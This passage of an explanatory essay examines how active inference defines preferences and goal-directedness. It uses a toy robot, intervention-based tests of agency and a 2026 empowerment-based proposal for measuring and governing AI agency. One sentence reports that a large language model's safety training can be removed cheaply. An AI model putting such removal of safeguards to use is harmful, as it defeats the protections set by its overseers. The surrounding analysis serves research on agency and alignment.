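According to the second premise, C specifies what the system is to bring about. Torresan and colleagues point out that minimising free energy does not by itself make an agent goal-directed, citing work by Anil Seth and by Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley. Someone also has to specify a preference distribution that produces useful behaviour.

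For example, suppose the robot's preference distribution, C, gives "light" and "dark" a probability of 0.5 each. The robot still minimises variational free energy and correctly infers which room it is probably in. But after it reads "dark", its expected free energy is 0.547 for both staying and crossing, so its choice depends only on habit. It has no goal concerning the light, though it would still wipe a dirty lens because that provides information.

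Some researchers think that nobody has to specify C, because a system's preferences are just the states it characteristically occupies. A fish spends nearly all its time in water, so on this view it prefers being in water. This fits the theory's starting point, that living things survive only within a limited range of states. But the view may imply that everything has a goal, since a stone at the bottom of a valley also stays within a limited range of states.

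Yon and colleagues report that any plausible biological system, including a bacterium or a birch tree, behaves as though it had a predictive model of its environment and acted to improve the model's fit. They see this as a useful link between biology and psychology, but would still distinguish systems that have predictions about the future, such as animals, from those that don't, such as viruses.

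The view also makes it hard to describe failure. Suppose the bulb in the charging room burns out and nobody replaces it. The sensor then reads "light" only 10% of the time in either room, whatever the robot does. If the robot's preferences were its characteristic readings, they would now give "dark" a probability of 0.9, and the robot would be succeeding perfectly. But its own C still gives "light" a probability of 0.9, so it makes sense to say that the robot is failing. The same is true of the agent that wanted red in a blue world.

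A defender could say that the relevant states are those characteristic of the kind, not of the individual. This helps with a sick animal, whose condition is unusual for its species, but not with cases where most members of a species fail. Most fish eggs die before they grow into adults, but dying young is not a fish's goal. Klein adds that existing is different from being well adapted. A change in the environment could make an organism sterile without ending its existence.

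Kulveit gives a more specific account of where human preferences come from, suggesting that evolution first built simple control systems for needs such as hunger and temperature, and later connected them to a general system for prediction. Genes then needed to fix only a few targets, because people could learn the rest. Someone who keeps needing warmth learns to expect to wear a jacket on cold days, and this expectation comes to work like a goal. On this account, the history of a preference explains what it is for, but a record of the states a person usually occupies would not.

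Kulveit applies the same idea to language models. He thinks a model trained only to predict text has no equivalent of a fixed prior, although later training to act as a helpful assistant may fix some of its beliefs about what such an assistant would write. Filan objects that people can remove a large model's safety training for less than a hundred dollars, which would be surprising if the training had given the model a fundamental preference. Kulveit agrees that the mechanism is very different in humans, who build their whole model of the world around their fixed priors.

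### Reading preferences from one situation

The third premise is that the system acts to reduce the divergence from C. Active inference agents do this only in part, because habits and the search for information also affect their choices. Some of Torresan and colleagues' agents gave failing routes better scores than successful ones. An agent that minimises risk may also prefer a gamble to its favourite outcome, which violates the independence axiom. Reducing divergence is therefore not the same as getting the best outcome as often as possible.

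There is also a problem for anyone who wants to check the premise by watching the system. The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to E(π) × e^(−F(π)) × e^(−G(π)), and only G depends on C. Suppose an observer sees the agent choose among a finite set of policies with probabilities p(π), all above zero. Take any C that has no zero entries and calculate G from it. Now choose the habit prior

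E(π) ∝ p(π) × e^(F(π) + G(π)).

The exponentials cancel, and the rule produces exactly p. In a single situation, any such C can therefore fit any such behaviour, given a suitable habit prior.

For example, the robot prefers "light" and has a habit of staying, and after reading "dark" it crosses with probability 0.58. A second robot could have a preference distribution that gives "dark" probability 0.9 and a habit that gives crossing probability 0.85. A third could have no preference and a weaker habit of crossing than the second. All three would cross equally often.

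In the many models that have no separate habit prior, a single choice is stronger evidence about C. Even then, fitting a C to behaviour wouldn't show that the system contains one. Klein (2020) argues in *Predictive Processing* that, for theories of the brain in general, describing a phenomenon with great mathematical precision doesn't show that you have found the mechanism behind it.

### Varying the situation

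A second situation separates the three robots. Suppose each has read "light" instead of "dark", so it is probably in the charging room.

| Robot | Crosses after "dark" | Crosses after "light" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers "light", habit of staying | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Prefers "dark", strong habit of crossing | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| No preference, weak habit of crossing | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The robots have the same habits in both situations, so the change in their behaviour must come from G. An observer who knows how the robot's model works can also calculate C from the size of the change. For the first robot, the log odds of crossing fall by 2.81, which implies a preference of 0.9 for "light".

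This depends on keeping everything else fixed. If an upper level could give the robot a new habit prior for each reading, the earlier argument would apply to each situation separately. The precision parameter that multiplies G can also hide the strength of a preference. A robot that prefers "light" with probability 0.75 and has a precision of 2 would behave like the first robot in both rows. The observer could use the dirty lens to tell them apart. If neither robot had habits or any idea which room it was in, the first would wipe the lens with probability 0.59 and the other with probability 0.68, because precision also multiplies the value of information.

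Mistaken beliefs are harder to rule out. Suppose a robot prefers "dark" with probability 0.9 but believes that crossing keeps it in the same room and staying takes it to the other one. If it had the first robot's habits, it would behave exactly like the first robot after either reading, with or without the dirty lens, and its attempts to find darkness would keep leading it to light.

An observer would have to wait for the robot to learn. Suppose it reads "dark", crosses, and then reads "light". This pair of readings is more than four times as probable if crossing changes the room as if it doesn't. After enough evidence like this, the robot would correct its model and start heading for the storeroom, whereas a robot that really preferred "light" would carry on as before.

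Kulveit's post *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* argues that it is hardly possible to separate motivations from beliefs in predictive minds, which he sees as a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer human values. For instance, someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, and an observer could mistake the prediction for a wish.

One commenter agrees that inferring values is difficult but doubts that predictive processing makes it harder. Ordinary expected utility theory already has a version of the problem, because some joint changes to an agent's probabilities and utilities don't affect its choices. The robot with its moves reversed supports this doubt, since a reward maximiser with the same mistake would be just as misleading. Kulveit's example differs because a prediction itself causes the behaviour. This could happen with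 optimistic priors, but not in a model that keeps C separate.

### Definitions based on interventions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The paper represents the system with a causal graph that includes the mechanisms that determine each variable, so an experimenter can alter a mechanism and see whether the system's policy changes.

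An engineer could apply this to the robot by swapping its controls, so that the "stay" command makes it cross and the "cross" command makes it stay. A robot that prefers "light" would learn about the change and swap its commands. The robot with only a habit would keep issuing the same commands.

A simple thermostat would fail this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room got cold. The system would pass only if it included an engineer who rewired the thermostat. This result seems reasonable, and the test also excludes the stone in the valley. But the answer then depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary and how long the system has to adapt.

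In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming it chooses at random. To make the prediction, they use the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility.

For two equally likely situations with two actions each, the highest possible score is 0.693 nats. The robot with no preference scores zero, because its choices don't depend on where the light is. The first robot in the table scores 0.13 for the goal of reading "light", and would score 0.20 without its habit of staying. A strong habit therefore lowers the robot's measured goal-directedness, even if its C stays the same.

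*Discovering Agents* tests for adaptation without requiring the goal to be known beforehand. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores how well a proposed goal explains behaviour, but the score depends on which goals the observer considers. If the observer allowed "having crossed" as a goal, a robot that always crossed would get the maximum score.

Neither definition requires a preference distribution. A reward maximiser could satisfy both, and a robot with a C could fail both if its habits outweighed C. For example, if the first robot's habit favoured staying by a million to one, it would almost never cross, even though its C would still give "light" a probability of 0.9.

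### A definition of AI agency

In April 2026, seven researchers including Friston proposed using active inference to define and measure agency in AI systems. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, argue that the usual definitions rely too heavily on autonomy and goal-directedness. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they propose three criteria:

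- **Intentionality:** the system acts on its own beliefs and desires.
- **Rationality:** its actions follow from its understanding of the world.
- **Explainability:** an observer can trace its actions to those internal states.

They argue that active inference agents meet all three conditions. The agent's beliefs about hidden states count as beliefs, the preference distribution C as desires, and expected free energy connects the two to action. They cite Junker and colleagues on the debate over whether beliefs and desires are separate, and hold that active inference preserves the distinction.

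Wilson and colleagues say that rationality is guaranteed given the agent's generative model, and that apparently irrational behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions. If an observer may choose these freely to fit what the agent does, almost no behaviour could count as irrational. The rationality criterion is therefore more informative when the designer can inspect the model, as with the robot's tables, than when an observer has to infer it.

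Empowerment, the measure of agency used here, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. It is high if the agent can reliably produce many different observations. The test is a small maze with cheese on one side and a shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it stays there.

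| Position | Empowerment | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit | intermediate |
| After going left or right first | 0 bits | low |
| After visiting the cue | 1.585 bits | high |

At the start, left and right give the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options. Visiting the cue reveals which side has the cheese and which has the shock, so all three actions then have different, predictable results. The agent plans only one step ahead, but it visits the cue for the information. Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent that minimises free energy can gain control over its environment without empowerment as a separate objective.

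The example shows how information can give an agent more control, but it is little evidence of whether the agent has a goal. The empowerment calculation doesn't use C, so an agent that wanted the shock would have the same scores in the same positions. All three scores also come from one agent at different points in the maze. When the agent reaches the cheese, it can no longer affect what it observes, so its empowerment falls to zero just as it achieves its goal.

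Wilson and colleagues considered a version of the measure that accounts for preferences. They set it aside as too narrow for their general claim, though they still think it useful for characterising agents. Under that version, an agent that likes cheese would score zero throughout, because it would always choose the cue and then the cheese.

The scores also depend on how the designer describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its position, so its three actions always have different results and its empowerment starts at its maximum. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest calculating empowerment only for the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. C would then determine which observations count towards the score, but the score still wouldn't show which of them the agent prefers.

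For governance, they also propose physical constraints for systems with no empowerment, a mix of direct controls and preference changes for those in between, and mainly social rules, norms and preference changes for those with the most. A three-action maze is weak support for this. In the maze, the same agent would need a different kind of governance after each move, although its preferences never changed.
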